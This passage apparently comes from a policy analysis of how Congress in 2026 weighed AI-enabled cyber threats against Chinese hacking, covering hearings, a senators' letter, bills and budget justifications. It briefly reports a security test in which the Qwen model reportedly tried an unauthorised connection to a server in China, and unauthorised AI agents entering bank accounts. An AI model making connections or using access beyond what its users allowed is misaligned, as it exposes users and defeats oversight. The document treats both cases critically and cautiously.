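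The witnesses described a danger that does not depend on China. Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum said that an agent able to find zero-days protects or exposes people depending on whether a defender or an attacker has it. But lawmakers kept returning to China, and some witnesses encouraged them, including Joyce, who said, "I don't think there's prize for second place in the AI race."

Democrats brought up a third subject, civil liberties. Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned that AI could greatly expand the government's own surveillance. He saw the danger in the US government's use of AI rather than in Chinese hackers or stray agents.

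### The Cantwell–Rounds letter

Five months later, two senators treated AI much more as a threat in its own right. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, and Mike Rounds, a Republican who chairs the Armed Services subcommittee on cybersecurity, wrote to Jay Clayton on 17 November. They urged the AI task force he leads, which they called the Super Intelligence Task Force, to launch a national effort against AI-enabled cyber threats. The Senate Commerce Committee (2026) published the letter, which gives four examples.

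The first was a set of serious, decades-old flaws that AI found in October in PHP, a programming language behind millions of websites. Governments and companies took sites offline to fix the flaws. In the second, major American banks reported that unauthorised AI agents were getting into customers' accounts, and the banks sometimes could not tell whether a customer had sent the agent. The third was a run of cyberattacks in Japan that led to large data breaches. In the fourth, researchers at Cohere, an AI company, said that Qwen, a Chinese AI model, had tried to make an unauthorised connection to a server in China during a security test.

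The four cases involve quite different problems. Repairing the PHP flaws was enough to take websites down, even without an attacker. A customer's agent that logs in to a bank may be doing what the customer wants, even if the bank hasn't agreed to it. Only the Japanese case is clearly about attacks, and the letter does not explain what AI contributed to them or who was responsible.

The senators wrote that the Qwen finding "does not establish deliberate malicious behavior". Software often contacts its developer's servers for ordinary reasons, such as checking for updates, so one attempted connection is weak evidence of spying. They included it as an example of the wider risk that a model could make connections its user doesn't know about. That risk applies to American models too.

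China appears only in that last example, and Cantwell and Rounds did not mention Volt Typhoon, Salt Typhoon or any other Chinese hacking campaign. Of the documents from Congress in 2026, theirs comes closest to treating AI as the main cyber threat, and its bipartisan authorship gives it weight. But they were writing to the head of an AI task force, so they could be expected to lead with AI, and they did not compare the danger from AI with the danger from China.

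They wanted the task force to bring together AI developers, security companies, infrastructure operators and federal agencies. It would help get defensive AI tools to banks, hospitals, utilities and small businesses. It would also work to secure the agents that do this defensive work, because an agent with enough access to repair a system can also damage it. They proposed a national challenge to shorten the time between finding a flaw and protecting people from it, with independent measurements of the speed and reliability of repairs.

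The senators relied most on NIST, which would write the standards, and CISA, which would help infrastructure operators adopt the tools. Earlier that year the White House had proposed cutting both. The senators asked Clayton for a plan specifying "the resources and authorities needed", but Congress has to provide the resources.

In the week of the letter, the House Homeland Security Committee held its hearing on worldwide threats to the homeland, where Walkinshaw questioned Mullin about staff. Flights across the country had stopped on 13 November, and banks and email services had also had outages. Walkinshaw said federal officials had shared no evidence of a cyberattack. The Transportation Department linked the halted flights to work on old equipment, and many of the other failures appeared to come from rushed repairs of flaws that AI had found. Such harm would be easy to leave out of a threat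 ranking because no hacker or disobedient agent causes it, though bank customers who couldn't make payments might have ranked it quite high.

### Bills on AI, and bills on China

AI companies and their critics were both pressing Congress to pass laws. In May more than 60 Trump allies, including the broadcaster Steve Bannon, called for mandatory testing and government approval of the most powerful models, comparing AI to aviation and nuclear systems. This put part of Trump's base closer to Senator Warner, who also wanted mandatory tests, than to the White House.

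Anthropic drafted its own AI safety bill and circulated it confidentially in Congress until Politico published it on 16 October. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by convincing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and outside evaluators would not need licences. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main AI safety bill already before Congress, and Anthropic promised to rewrite the wording on state laws, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The Commerce Department's export letter had taken two Anthropic models offline in a day, and a court would presumably take longer, so Anthropic, like any company that had been through this, had an obvious interest in the slower procedure.

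Smaller measures dealt with ordinary cyber defence. In June Warner introduced a bill to restore federal money for a programme that shares cyber threat information, and wrote to every governor about state and local defences (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Warner unveils bill to restore cyber information-sharing program funding*). The bill would help against both Chinese hackers and AI-assisted criminals, but it attracted much less notice than the arguments over frontier models.

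The defence authorisation bill is often the best opportunity to pass such measures, because Congress enacts one nearly every year and members attach other proposals to it. The Senate's bill for fiscal 2027, S. 4784, had not yet become law by mid-November. Authorisation bills set policy, while appropriations bills supply the money, so even a firm instruction on AI or China can achieve little without funding.

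The work of the House China committee changed more visibly. In January 2024 its main concern was Volt Typhoon. By early 2026 it was hearing complaints that Chinese firms were copying American models, and in April its chairman, John Moolenaar, joined the investigation of Chinese AI models in American systems. The committee was still focused on China, but it was spending more of its time on Chinese AI.

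Moolenaar's investigation also shows why hearings and bills are hard to count by topic. No reliable yearly count of those on AI and those on China seems to be available. Anyone making one would have to decide whether to list the June hearing under AI, its subject, or under China, which members kept asking about.

### Which threat opened the purse

Appropriators have to explain their spending, and their explanations are a better guide to Congress's priorities than hearing titles. In June 2026, two months after the alarm over Mythos began, House Republicans set aside $31 million for critical posts at CISA. The House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Releases FY27 Homeland Security Appropriations Bill* (2026) cites "threats from foreign adversaries, such as China" as the reason and does not mention AI. Democrats who wanted more for CISA also cited attacks by foreign adversaries, and Thompson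 named Iran and China when he condemned the White House request in April.

The pattern was similar in the Senate in November. Susan Collins, who chairs the Appropriations Committee, recommended the foreign affairs bill partly because it would counter China's "expanding influence" (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* (Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans) justifies funding the export-control bureau by the need to protect advanced technology from foreign adversaries. It recommends $11.5 billion for the FBI to pursue gangs, fraud, child predators, foreign spies and terrorists, and does not mention hackers or AI.

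Citing China may be a more useful way to argue for funding than citing the dangers of AI. Members of both parties accept the argument, it requires no view on whether AI is dangerous, and it has worked before. An appropriator who was privately more worried about AI might still have cited China as the reason for the $31 million. The wording is therefore better evidence of what persuades Congress to spend than of what its members fear.

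The budgets depended less on any threat than on domestic politics. The White House cut CISA because of an old quarrel and a wish to shrink civilian government. The Department of Homeland Security, which includes CISA, went 11 weeks without regular funding because of a dispute over immigration. Congress softened the cuts to CISA but still left the agency with less money than it had during the worst of the Chinese intrusions, and with about as many staff as it had after the first round of departures.

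All of these decisions also started from budgets that officials drew up before Mythos. The White House will prepare its fiscal 2028 request after most of a year of alarm about AI. By law that request is due on 1 February 2027, the same day as the next Annual Threat Assessment, but the fiscal 2027 request arrived two months late.
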